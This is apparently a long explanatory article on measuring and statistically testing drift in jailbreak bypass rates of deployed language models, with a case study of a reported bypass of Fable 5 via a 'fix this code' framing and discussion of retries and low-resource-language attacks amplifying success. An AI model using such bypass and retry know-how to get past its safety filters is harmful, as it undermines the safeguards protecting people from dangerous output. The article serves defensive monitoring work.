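# Detecting drift in safety-filter bypass rates of deployed models over time

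## What is a bypass rate, and what can make it rise?

Companies that offer large language models to the public use safety filters, a term for any layer meant to stop harmful output such as instructions for a weapon or working attack software. A bypass, more commonly called a jailbreak, is an attempt that obtains output the filters should have stopped. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) treats the two terms as synonyms. The bypass rate is the share of attempts that a human or automated judge counts as bypasses. Research papers call it the attack success rate (ASR).

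Developers and outside testers measure this rate repeatedly for the same product to check whether its protection still holds. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a defence can degrade after deployment as developers update models and add tools, users change their habits and attackers adapt. The measured rate can also rise when the protection has not changed. Methods for telling these cases apart are still new. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and a literature review. They found few validated methods for monitoring AI systems after release, and they list drift detection as an unsolved problem.

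### The layers around a deployed model

The developer trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests. It also runs classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems that screen what the user sends and what the model writes, and block the exchange if either looks harmful. Later, staff and slower automated tools check the logs for signs of misuse. Anthropic uses all three layers for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, and concedes that none of them is a perfect defence on its own.

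A bypass is an attempt that gets past the trained refusals and the live classifiers, whether or not anyone finds it in the logs later. Log review doesn't change whether an attempt counts as a bypass, because it cannot stop an answer that the user has already read. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), classifiers that review logs can perform better than live ones because they don't have to be fast or use little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a cascade that limits compute by running the more demanding check only on content that has already been flagged.

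Any of these parts can change while the product keeps its name. Anthropic reports that it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days to fix a newly found weakness. It also lets some vetted customers use its models without the live classifiers, so two accounts may have different filters on the same day. The tested system can also differ from the one users get. The 2025 report's large red-teaming exercise, in which testers attacked the system to find its weaknesses, used bigger classifiers than the deployed ones and tolerated more blocking of harmless requests. Anthropic warns that the deployed version may be less robust.

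Testers also have to define "output the filters should have stopped." Anthropic deliberately sets Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, a zone it calls the safety margin. A prompt that slips through into that zone has bypassed a filter but gained almost nothing. Anthropic counts it as a minor jailbreak, but another tester could reasonably score it as a full success or as no success. Such disputes have already reached the press, as in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A team that wants a usable time series has to choose its scoring rule before testing starts and keep to it.

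### From an attempt to a percentage

The tester starts with a request that the model should refuse, often wrapped in a technique for getting past the filters. Attempts that share a technique or template form an attack family. The tester sends each attempt to the system under fixed settings and records the response, which may be an answer, a refusal or a notice that a classifier has blocked the exchange. A judge, which may be a person, a simple rule or another language model, then decides whether the response counts as a bypass. The bypass rate is the number of bypasses divided by the number of attempts.

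In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write this procedure in symbols. A system $L$ with configuration $\phi$ returns a response $R = L(P;\phi)$ to a prompt $P$, and a judge $J$ maps the response and the prompt to 1 (success) or 0. The measured rate is the average of these scores, but the tester wants to know the probability that an attack succeeds, given a stated population of harmful requests, stated attack conditions and a success criterion $s$ that is always correct. Statisticians call this target quantity an estimand. Nobody has access to $s$, so testers use $J$ instead, which is sometimes a poor substitute.

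A measured bypass rate depends on how answers are scored as well as on the filters, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers ran eight attack methods on three small open-weight models, with 50 harmful requests each, and scored the results in three ways. One method translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. A keyword rule, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave this method 144 successes out of 150 (96.0%). A classifier trained on human preferences gave it 94, and a language model following written instructions for judging how specific and convincing each answer was gave it 4 (2.7%). When the researchers read the 50 final answers from one of the models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. They had no independent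 human labels for the whole set, so their results cannot establish which judge was right overall.

### Scheduled probes and logged traffic

One of the two sources of bypass attempts is probes, which are test prompts that a team sends to see whether the filters work. A probe set is a collection of probes. With scheduled probes, the team knows the exact denominator of the bypass rate because it knows how many it sent. It can also send the same probes again the next week and keep every answer for a second judgement. But probes are artificial, and a probe set covers only the attacks its makers thought of. Rao and colleagues add that controlled tests leave out the dynamics of real use. They also cite cases in which models detected that they were being evaluated, so models may behave differently in tests than in service.

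Logged traffic comes from real users, but a bypass rate divides successes by attempts, and the logs show neither directly. Someone who asks how a poison works may be an attacker or a pharmacology student, so counting attempts requires interpretation. Successes are even harder to count, because a log review counts only the bypasses it finds. Suppose users achieve 200 bypasses a month and the review catches half of them. If the developer then installs a better detector that catches 80%, the recorded count rises from 100 to 160 even though the filters haven't changed.

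Some quantities, such as the refusal rate, can be measured directly from traffic because they are visible in logs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that the new classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38% on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Bypasses are harder to measure because logs don't show an attacker's intention. To partly address this, Anthropic pays outside researchers to attack its classifiers and runs its monitoring tools on their sessions too. Since everyone in that programme is trying to get through, the sessions show what share of known attackers the monitoring detects. That share may be different for unknown attackers, who have good reason to hide.

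### Seventeen successes

Suppose a team sends 500 probes to a deployed model every week and collects one answer to each. Over a long baseline, 2% of the probes succeed, or 10 in an average week. Then 17 succeed in one week, or 3.4%. Has the true rate moved towards 4%, which would average 20 a week?

It helps to write down what the week's figure depends on:

$$\text{measured rate}_t = f(S_t, A_t, Q_t, J_t, C_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

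In week $t$, $S$ is the system with all its filters, $A$ is the mix of attempts, $Q$ is the probe set, $J$ is the judge and $C$ is the test settings. $\varepsilon$ is chance. Any one of these six terms could have produced the 17.

A change in the system is the most obvious explanation for a rise in the bypass rate. An update may have weakened the model's refusals, or the developer may have loosened a classifier on purpose because it was blocking too many programmers. The change can also be further from the model. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists the tools, the document retrieval and the refusal policy as places where drift can begin.

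The mix of attempts is the proportion that comes from each attack family. A change in the mix can raise the bypass rate even if no family becomes more effective. Suppose one family succeeds 11% of the time and every other family succeeds 1% of the time. If 50 of 500 probes come from the stronger family, the expected number of bypasses is 10. If 120 come from it, the expected number is 17.

A probe set can change even when the proportions of its families stay the same, because teams replace individual prompts that have gone stale. If a team replaces 50 prompts that succeed 2% of the time with 50 that succeed 16% of the time, the expected total number of successes again rises from 10 to 17.

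Then there is the judge. For the simple case in which it errs equally often on all answers of a kind, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true bypass rate, TPR the share of real bypasses that the judge recognises and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as bypasses. At a low bypass rate nearly all the answers are harmless, so the second term has great leverage. Let the judge recognise all ten real bypasses and misread just 7 of the other 490 answers, an error rate of 1.4%. The count is 17.

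Test settings include the temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of words), the maximum length of an answer, the hidden instructions that precede the conversation, and the number of tries per probe. The number of tries is easy to change by accident. If a new version of the test software sends each probe twice and records a bypass when either answer succeeds, a 2% rate per try becomes $1-0.98^2$, or 3.96%, assuming that every probe has the same 2% chance and that the tries are independent. If instead ten of 500 probes always work and the other 490 never do, the rate stays at 2%.

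Real models fall somewhere in between. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older open-weight model from Meta. Their language-model judge found no successes when the model answered each request once. With 100 answers per request, it found at least one success for half of the requests. In an informal reading by hand, the share was about 42%.

The measured bypass rate can rise by chance even when nothing has changed. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a probe that failed last week may succeed this week. If each of the 500 probes independently has a 2% chance of success, the weekly count of successes averages 10, with a standard deviation of about 3, so a count of 12 or 13 would be unsurprising. It is harder to tell whether a count of 17 reflects chance or a real change.

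These causes also tend to occur together. A new model version is a natural time to refresh the probes and upgrade the judge, but a team that does all three in one week will struggle to tell which change affected the bypass rate. The effects can also cancel out. If the filters get weaker while the judge gets stricter about what counts as a bypass, the measured rate may stay at a reassuring 2%.

### Which rises are real

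A real rise in the bypass rate can happen in two ways. The filters may have become weaker against the same attacks, or they may be as good as before while attackers have found better methods, so that users can now obtain more harmful output. In its 2025 report, Anthropic expects both sides to keep adapting, so the effectiveness of its safeguards "may shift dynamically".

Weakened filters and improved attackers require different responses. If an update weakened the filters, engineers can find that update and undo or repair it. If attackers improved, the developer has to collect examples of the new technique and train a classifier on them. The bypass rate on a fixed probe set rises when filters weaken, but stays at 2% however inventive attackers become. It jumps only when the team adds the new technique to its probes, which may be months after the technique began to circulate. The rise caused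 by the 120 probes from the stronger family is therefore ambiguous. It is an artefact if the team sampled those probes for convenience, but it reflects greater exposure if the team was following what attackers now do, even though every filter performs as it did before.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, recommends testing each update on two sets of requests: a persistent set to show what the update changed and a fresh set to show how the system handles new kinds of request. It also defines a drift statistic, the share of requests for which two successive versions choose different outcomes (such as answering or abstaining), and cautions that a changed outcome may be an improvement. The net change in bypasses can hide many of these changed outcomes. For example, a rise from 10 bypasses to 17 could mean that seven more requests got through, or that twelve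 more got through and five that used to get through were blocked.

A bypass rate also does not measure severity. A slip into the safety margin and a technique that opens a whole class of dangerous output each count as one success. By contrast, a draft scale that Anthropic published in July 2026 has five severity bands, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

### False alarms, missed changes and delay

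The team with 17 successes has to decide whether to act. Xie treats this as a problem of change detection, a branch of statistics that developed around quality control. The method is to compute a running score from the data and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing has changed. A missed change is a real rise that triggers no alarm. Continuous monitoring often catches a missed change later, and the useful measure is then the detection delay, the time or number of probes between the change and the alarm.

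A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. If the team raises an alarm whenever a week has 13 or more successful bypasses, an unchanged 2% rate will trigger it about one week in five, and the engineers will soon ignore it. With a threshold of 20, false alarms come less than once in five years on average. But if the true rate has doubled to 4%, only about half of the weeks will reach that threshold, so the average wait is close to two weeks, or nearly 1,000 probes. The weekly schedule adds further delay, since a filter that fails the day after a test run won't be tested for six more days.

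A false alarm takes up engineers' time and may push a developer to tighten its classifiers in a hurry, which makes things worse for people with harmless requests. A delay in detecting a real rise allows the bypasses to continue.

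## Which bypass rates can be compared across dates?

The alarm in the example compares 17 bypasses with a baseline of 10, which is valid only if both counts measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues, who examine when this condition holds, argue that measured rates matter only as evidence about the target quantities they estimate, so a comparison is only as good as the match between those quantities.

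The success criterion, the population of harmful requests and the attack conditions together define the target quantity. This combination is called a probabilistic threat model. Changing any part of it changes the target quantity, even if the model and its filters stay the same.

They set two conditions for comparing rates. The target quantities must be similar enough for the comparison to be meaningful (conceptual coherence), and each measured rate must accurately reflect its own target quantity (measurement validity). In their medical example, 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% on the standard treatment. If the 65% is survival after two years and the 40% is survival after three, the new drug may be no better, and enrolling more patients would not show whether it is. A significance test accounts only for sampling variation, not for a difference in what the two rates measure.

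### How many tries count as one attempt

The commonest mismatch in jailbreak research concerns retries. If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each try independently has a $p$ = 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one try and 98% for 392 tries. The number 392 comes from a comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another on Llama 2 13B. Chouldechova and colleagues worked out that the 89% method drew 392 answers per request (eight at each of 49 settings) and counted as a success if any one of them succeeded, while the other method had a single final answer. They conclude only that we can't tell from these figures which method is better.

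To see how much the counting rule mattered, they collected 49 answers to each of the same 100 harmful requests at each of the 49 settings, which control how randomly the model chooses its words. On the 13B model, the one-try rate stayed near 0.2 at almost every setting and shifted only at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries was higher and rose as the settings became more random.

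The two measures differ because randomness spreads the chance of success across more requests. At less random settings, many requests have almost no chance of succeeding. More randomness gives some of these a small chance and reduces the larger chances of others, so the average hardly changes. Retries magnify the small chances, so a request that succeeds 2% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 tries.

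A separate test on the smaller Llama 2 7B used 160 requests from a study by Chu and colleagues. Simply repeating each request up to 50 times gave a bypass rate of 0.83. For the same model and requests, Chu and colleagues had reported 0.31 for single tries and 0.88 for the best of 17 attack methods. These figures are only roughly comparable because the studies used different judges, and the 0.83 depends on a very high temperature of 2.0. Both models are also several years old. The formula applies to newer systems, but there is no reason to expect the same rates.

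Nguyen and colleagues found that the number of tries can even reverse the ranking of two attack methods. On Vicuna-7B, another small open model, one method led the other by 32 percentage points under the original settings but trailed by 50 when both were limited to five answers per request. They also cut the first method's parallel searches from five to one, so they can't attribute the reversal to the answer limit alone.

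Now suppose that a dashboard tracks the 500 weekly probes with one try each, and that someone later raises the retry limit. The effect depends on how the chance of success is spread across the probes, which the weekly total does not reveal. This table gives the expected number of bypasses for three spreads, all of which produce about 10 at one try:

| Tries per probe | Every probe succeeds 2% of the time | 33 probes succeed 30% of the time, the rest never | 10 probes always succeed, the rest never |
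| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 17 | 10 |
| 5 | 48 | 27 | 10 |
| 10 | 91 | 32 | 10 |
| 50 | 318 | 33 | 10 |

In the middle case, raising the limit from one try to two turns 10 into 17. The team can't undo this by applying the formula backwards to the total, because it doesn't know which column applies. But if the software logs every try separately, the team can get a comparable rate by counting only the first try on both dates. This works even if the software stops at the first success. The team can't convert a one-try rate into a two-try rate this way, because the log contains no second tries.

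Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments partly because the logs from earlier studies were too coarse to correct in this way. Both rates are still useful, since the one-try rate describes users who ask once and the many-try rate describes those who keep asking. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting cumulative failures under repeated questioning to account for the persistent users. A dashboard can plot the two rates as separate lines, each labeled with its number of tries.

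### Prompts that don't test the policy

Even with matching retry limits, the requests may not represent the harm the team wants to measure. Chu and colleagues wrote ten requests for each of 16 categories of forbidden use, drawing on the policies of large AI providers. Without any attack, between 31% and 52% of the requests succeeded, depending on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues wondered whether the models were that unsafe, so they compared the ten requests on political activities with OpenAI's usage policy. Complying would clearly break the policy for one request and clearly would not for two, while the other seven were borderline. Many of the ten only asked whether the model was able to do something forbidden. In the sample answers Chu and colleagues published, Llama 3 refused the one clear violation.

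This was one team's reading of one category, and another team might sort the borderline cases differently. Even so, it undermines the claim by Chu and colleagues that attacks in this category bypassed OpenAI's stated prohibition more than 80% of the time on two OpenAI models.

Flawed prompts that stay the same can still be used to measure a trend if the flaw affects both dates equally. But developers often try to make their models refuse fewer innocent questions, and an update that succeeds will raise the bypass rate on a probe set full of such questions. That increase would reflect a real change in the model's helpfulness, not a weaker safety filter.

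The provider's policy can also change. OpenAI revised its usage policy several times after the study by Chu and colleagues, so Chouldechova and colleagues had to judge the requests against the version that was probably in force at the time. A success criterion defined only as "violates the provider's policy" therefore changes meaning whenever the provider revises the policy.

Repeating the same procedure does not guarantee a valid comparison either. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that developers include in their next model's training data without the testers' knowledge. The questions and scoring stay the same, but the second result no longer measures what the first did. Conversely, different prompts can measure the same concept, as in the English and French tests that a system serving Canada needs. Even with the same judge, a comparison can be misleading, because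 the judge may make more mistakes on one system's answers than on another's.

### The Fable 5 suspension

The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 depended on how much a single bypass mattered. A bypass rate could not have settled that question, even if it had been comparable across dates. One extra success in 500 probes raises a 2% rate to only 2.2%.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* confirms the date of the order, its withdrawal on 30 June, and a partial release of Mythos 5 in between.

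The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's filters. Accounts of what they obtained differ. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described a small number of minor software flaws that were already public. Anthropic's fuller account at the end of June added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported the government's position that the bypass gave Fable 5 capabilities on the level of Mythos. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* cites Politico's reporting that the prompts drew out restricted information related to cyberattacks.

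The closest to an independent account comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. Willison (2026) quotes her as saying that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it, and the researchers then manually turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs. According to Techzine's *'Fix this code'*, Moussouris holds that no jailbreak took place. However, Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that she found that the jailbreak was easy but that the model's value to defenders outweighs the risk. It is therefore unclear whether Moussouris would count the episode as a bypass.

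She is also not fully independent. According to Techzine, she says she is the only outside expert who has read the report, and CyberScoop reports that Anthropic gave her the copy. She had joined more than a hundred security specialists in asking the government to reverse the order.

Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same. It says that in its own tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and other models found the same flaws, and that every model tested could reproduce the exploit code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Moussouris's description of the Amazon research makes this plausible, because known and planted flaws should be easier to find than new ones, but she did not repeat Anthropic's comparison.

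Before restoring access on 1 July, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The announcement does not include the number of attempts behind this figure or the number of tries each attacker had. If 1% of tries got through and the tries were independent, someone with 50 tries would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic adds that what still gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker, but that claim is about severity, not the bypass rate. It also reports that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong, though this is Anthropic's summary of their view. The 99% figure covers only one technique, so a probe set with few examples of it would show little change.

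Anthropic concedes that the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that the debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 when the benchmark group BridgeMind reran its tests after the relaunch. Nobody has independently verified those numbers. BridgeMind blamed the new guardrails for sending too many tasks to Opus 4.8, the older model that takes over when the classifier blocks a request.

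This handover can also distort a bypass rate. When the classifier stops a probe, a different model may still answer it in full. A judge who sees only the text could then record a bypass of Fable 5 even though its filter worked.

### Scoring severity

Anthropic's draft severity scale, which it published after the relaunch and is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, scores each cyber jailbreak on four axes:

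- Capability gain is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is the number of distinct offensive tasks for which the technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily someone else could obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores determines a provisional level. Assessors may raise that level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. A finding with no capability gain automatically receives the lowest level, whatever its other scores would have been.

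The dispute over Fable 5 is largely about capability gain. If Anthropic is right that common models could do the same work, the Amazon finding belongs at the bottom of the scale, even though the technique was easy to find and use. If the government was right about Mythos-level capabilities, the finding belongs much higher. Applying the scale doesn't settle this, because someone still has to run the comparison with other models, and a developer that runs it has an interest in the result.

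Severity scores are no easier to compare across dates than bypass rates. Anthropic gives the example of a hypothetical jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. If the model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. If a model finds it today, the gain is zero, because every scanner detects it. A severity score may therefore fall only because other tools have improved, even though the model does the same thing.

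### When the blocking margin widens

Classifier settings affect the success criterion too. If a bypass is any output that the filters should have stopped, then more outputs count as bypasses when a developer expands what the filters are meant to block. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than any earlier model, and the new classifier blocks still more.

Suppose 60 of the 500 weekly probes ask for low-risk security work that the old filters allowed. The model answers all 60, and none of these answers count as bypasses. Ten of the other 440 probes succeed, which gives the usual bypass rate of 2%. The developer then extends the margin to cover the low-risk work. The classifiers now stop 50 of the 60 low-risk probes, and successes among the other 440 fall from ten to seven. But the ten low-risk answers that still get through now count as bypasses, which brings the total to 17. The bypass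 rate has therefore risen from 2% to 3.4%, even though the testers got 70 answers before the change and only 17 after it. Narrowing the margin could likewise lower the rate while letting more answers through.

The remedy is to define success by what the answer contains rather than by what the filter currently blocks. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into prohibited uses, high-risk and low-risk work that can serve attack or defence, and benign uses. A team could count only answers in the prohibited and high-risk categories as bypasses and report successes in the margin separately. If all the successes among the 440 probes were in the margin, the rate in the example would fall from 2% to 1.4%.

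Even these categories need a date, because what they cover can change. Anthropic says it may add or remove prohibited uses, and it treats searching for software flaws as high-risk only when other widely available models can't easily find them. As those models improve, the same answer can go from high-risk to low-risk without any change to the policy's wording.

### What to record each time

A later analyst can adjust for many changes in method, but only if the team kept the details. For each measurement, it should store:

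- the success criterion in full, the dated policy behind it and the rule for borderline answers
- the exact probe set, with the attack family and type of harm for each probe, and the population of requests it is supposed to represent
- the maximum number of tries, the rule for stopping, whether later tries respond to earlier refusals, and the result of every try
- the versions of the model and its classifiers, the type of account, the blocking margin as far as the developer discloses it, and which model wrote each answer
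- the temperature, length limit and hidden instructions, plus the hardware and numerical precision if the team runs the model itself (Chouldechova and colleagues sometimes got different answers at a setting that should always give the same one)
- the judge's version and instructions, its known error rates for each system and attack family, and the full text of every answer, so that a different judge can score it later
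- the share of harmless requests that the filters blocked in the same period
- the severity of each success, with the date and the list of tools and models that served as the comparison for capability gain

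## Could chance alone explain the rise?

Five hundred independent probes with a true bypass rate of 2% behave like 500 tosses of a coin that lands heads 2% of the time. The number of bypasses follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of 17 or more is

$$P(X\ge 17)=\sum_{k=17}^{500}\binom{500}{k}\,0.02^k\,0.98^{500-k}\approx 0.026$$

Results this bad would occur in about one week in 39 if the system's true bypass rate were still 2%, and in 78% of weeks if it had doubled to 4%.

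The chance that nothing has changed depends on how often real changes happen, so it can be much higher than 2.6%. Suppose the true rate is 4% in one week out of 50 and 2% in all the others. Then only about 38% of the weeks with 17 or more bypasses have a real rise. A real rise is more likely if the developer released an update the day before, so the team should then be more concerned about the same 17 bypasses.

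An interval gives the range of true rates that fit the count. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which for $s$ successes in $n$ attempts runs from

$$B\left(\tfrac{\alpha}{2};\,s,\,n-s+1\right)\quad\text{to}\quad B\left(1-\tfrac{\alpha}{2};\,s+1,\,n-s\right)$$

Here $B$ is a quantile of the beta distribution, and $\alpha$ is 0.05 for a 95% interval. The lower end is the rate at which 17 or more bypasses would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 17 or fewer would. For 17 in 500, the interval is 1.99% to 5.4%, so the old rate of 2% is just inside it and 4% is well inside.

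Beyer and colleagues complain that the usual public test sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts and that some studies use as few as 40. In their example, 75 successes out of 150 are compatible with any true rate from 41.7% to 58.3%.

A week without any bypasses also leaves the true rate uncertain. It could still be near 0.6%, or about one bypass in every 170 attempts, because at that rate the chance that all 500 probes fail is $0.994^{500}$, about 5%.

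All of this treats the 2% baseline as exactly known. If the team has only one earlier week of data, with 10 bypasses, both counts are noisy. A standard test of two proportions then gives about a 9% chance of a rise at least this large if the true bypass rate has not changed.

### Probes that share a template

The binomial calculation assumes that probe results are independent, but in real probe sets they often aren't. Beyer and colleagues describe the prompts in common test sets as highly repetitive, and a team can easily build 500 probes by putting many requests into a few attack templates. If a template gets one request past the filters, it will probably work with others.

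Suppose the 500 probes consist of 25 templates with 20 requests each, and the results within a template have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.1. The design effect is the factor by which this clustering multiplies the variance of the measured rate. With $m$ requests per template, it is

$$1+(m-1)\rho = 1+19\times 0.1 = 2.9$$

The 500 probes give only as much information as about 172 independent ones (500/2.9), so the interval around the observed 3.4% widens to roughly 1–7%.

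Even a correlation of 0.1 can make high weekly counts much more common. It arises, for example, if about one template in six succeeds with 11.8% of its requests and the rest never succeed. If the team draws new templates of this kind every week, the average rate stays at 2%, but 17 or more bypasses will occur in about 12% of weeks, or roughly one in eight, rather than the one in 39 that first appeared.

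Adding requests to the same templates helps little. At this correlation, 25 templates cannot provide more information than 250 independent probes, however many requests the team puts into each. Using 500 templates with one request each would provide as much information as 500 independent probes.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the size of this problem on ordinary question-and-answer tests of Anthropic models. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the true one. Miller compared the naive standard error with a clustered one, which accounts for how strongly results within each group move together. The clustered error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in many languages, and 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H.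 Squaring these ratios gives design effects of about 9.3, 3.5 and 1.2. None of these tests measures bypasses, so a team has to estimate the correlation within groups from its own logs.

Clustering is less of a problem if the team sends the same 500 probes every week. Miller separates the variance of a score into a part from which questions were drawn and a part from randomness in the answers. With a fixed probe set, the first part is the same every week, so it can't cause a rise. If the same ten probes always succeed and the rest never do, chance can't produce 17 bypasses. The wider error still applies to any claim about attacks beyond the 500. It also matters when a single event affects a whole template, since that can cause many bypasses at once.

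### Running the same probes again

A fixed probe set also allows a paired test, which compares each probe's results across the two runs. McNemar's test uses only the probes whose result changed. If nothing about the system has changed, each of these probes is equally likely to have gone from blocked to successful or the other way, so the number that became successful should follow the same distribution as the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses.

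Suppose a reference run had 10 bypasses and the new run has 17. The strength of the evidence depends on how many probes succeeded in both:

| Succeeded in both runs | Only in the reference run | Only in the new run | Chance of a rise at least this lopsided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 7 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 5 | 12 | 7.2% |
| 0 | 10 | 17 | 12.4% |

In the top row, all seven changes go in the same direction, like seven coin flips that all land heads. In the bottom row, the successes come from entirely different probes, and pairing gives no advantage.

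Miller gives a formula for the number of questions a paired comparison needs:

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

In this formula, $\delta$ is the difference to detect and $\omega^2$ measures how unevenly the true change is spread across questions. The $\sigma^2$ terms are the average randomness in the answers, and each $K$ is the number of answers per question. The $z$ values set the rates of false alarms and missed changes. With the usual choice of 5% false alarms and 80% of real differences caught, the first bracket is about 7.85.

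For a rise from 2% to 4%, the formula requires about 1,140 probes per run if every probe has the same chance of success and gets one answer. If the answers are perfectly repeatable and the rise consists only of new successes, about 385 are enough. Most probe sets will need a number between these two. Collecting several answers per probe reduces the random variation, but the team must then average them for each probe, because counting them as separate probes would bring back the clustering problem.

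Pairing doesn't remove clustering either. If all seven new successes in the top row use the same template, the team may have seen one change instead of seven, and the 0.8% is far too low. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) avoids this problem by treating a question and its six paraphrases as one unit. It pairs answers from two versions of a model and repeatedly resamples whole questions to estimate the uncertainty in the difference between them.

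Kaplan also ran a null test, which any team can copy, by asking an unchanged model every question twice and counting how often the method reported a difference. On questions about self-interested behaviour, 2 of 40 such comparisons produced a 95% interval that excluded zero, as expected by chance. The study's 35 harmful requests, each in a single wording, could reliably reveal only shifts of at least 11 to 23 percentage points, so a set that small would miss a move from 2% to 4%.

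Random variation also comes from sources other than sampling. In Kaplan's experiments, readings of an unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between server instances. The experiments cover only two small open models, but a team that expects to notice a 2-point rise should check how much its own setup varies.

### Fifty-two looks a year

The 2.6% applies to one week that the team chose in advance. A team that tests every week and raises an alarm at 17 takes that risk 52 times a year. If the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

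$$1-(1-0.026)^{52}\approx 0.74$$

Testing several attack families separately raises the risk of a false alarm. Ten independent tests with a 2.6% risk each give a 23% chance of at least one false alarm every week. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired and clustered calculations to many models at once, and finds that a ranking is trustworthy only after the analyst accounts for both pairing and the number of comparisons.

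Repeated looks also happen when a result is almost convincing. A team sees 15 bypasses, sends another 200 probes "to be sure", and stops as soon as the total looks significant. If it keeps adding probes this way, it will eventually get a significant result even from an unchanged system. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces warnings about the practice back to the 1940s and cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) points out that the practice also inflates the false-positive rate in audits of language models, and Xie recommends methods that remain valid under repeated use.

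The simplest correction divides the allowed risk of a false alarm evenly among the weekly checks. Keeping that risk at 5% per year allows about 0.1% per week, which raises the threshold from 17 bypasses to 22. If a system's true bypass rate has doubled, its weekly count reaches 22 in only 35% of weeks.

A confirmation run is often better. When the team sees 17 or more bypasses, it sends 500 fresh probes and raises an alarm only if that second run also has 17 or more. With independent probes, the chance of a false alarm in a year falls to about 3.4%, and a doubled bypass rate triggers an alarm 61% of the time. The rule works only if the team judges the second run on its own, because the first was selected for being high.

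### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald developed a more economical approach in the 1940s. His sequential probability ratio test compares two exact hypotheses after every observation. For a true rate of 4% against 2%, it keeps a running ratio of how probable the data are under each:

$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{0.04}{0.02}\right)^{\text{successes}}\left(\frac{0.96}{0.98}\right)^{\text{failures}}$$

Each success multiplies the ratio by 2, and each failure multiplies it by 0.9796. Beforehand, the tester chooses $\alpha$, the tolerable chance of a false alarm, and $\beta$, the tolerable chance of missing a real rise to 4%. The tester concludes that the rate is 4% when the ratio reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$ and 2% when it falls to $\beta/(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha$ at 5% and $\beta$ at 20%, these limits are 16 and 0.21.

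A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 425 probes. According to Wald's approximations, the sequential test needs on average about 240 if the true rate is 4% and about 210 if it is 2%, because it often has enough evidence to stop early.

The lower limit makes the test awkward for continuous monitoring. If none of the first 76 probes bypasses the filter, the test stops and accepts the 2% rate, which happens about a fifth of the time even when the rate really is 2%. Stopping there is sensible in an experiment, but a deployed model may change the next day, so the team has to keep monitoring even if last week's rate was fine.

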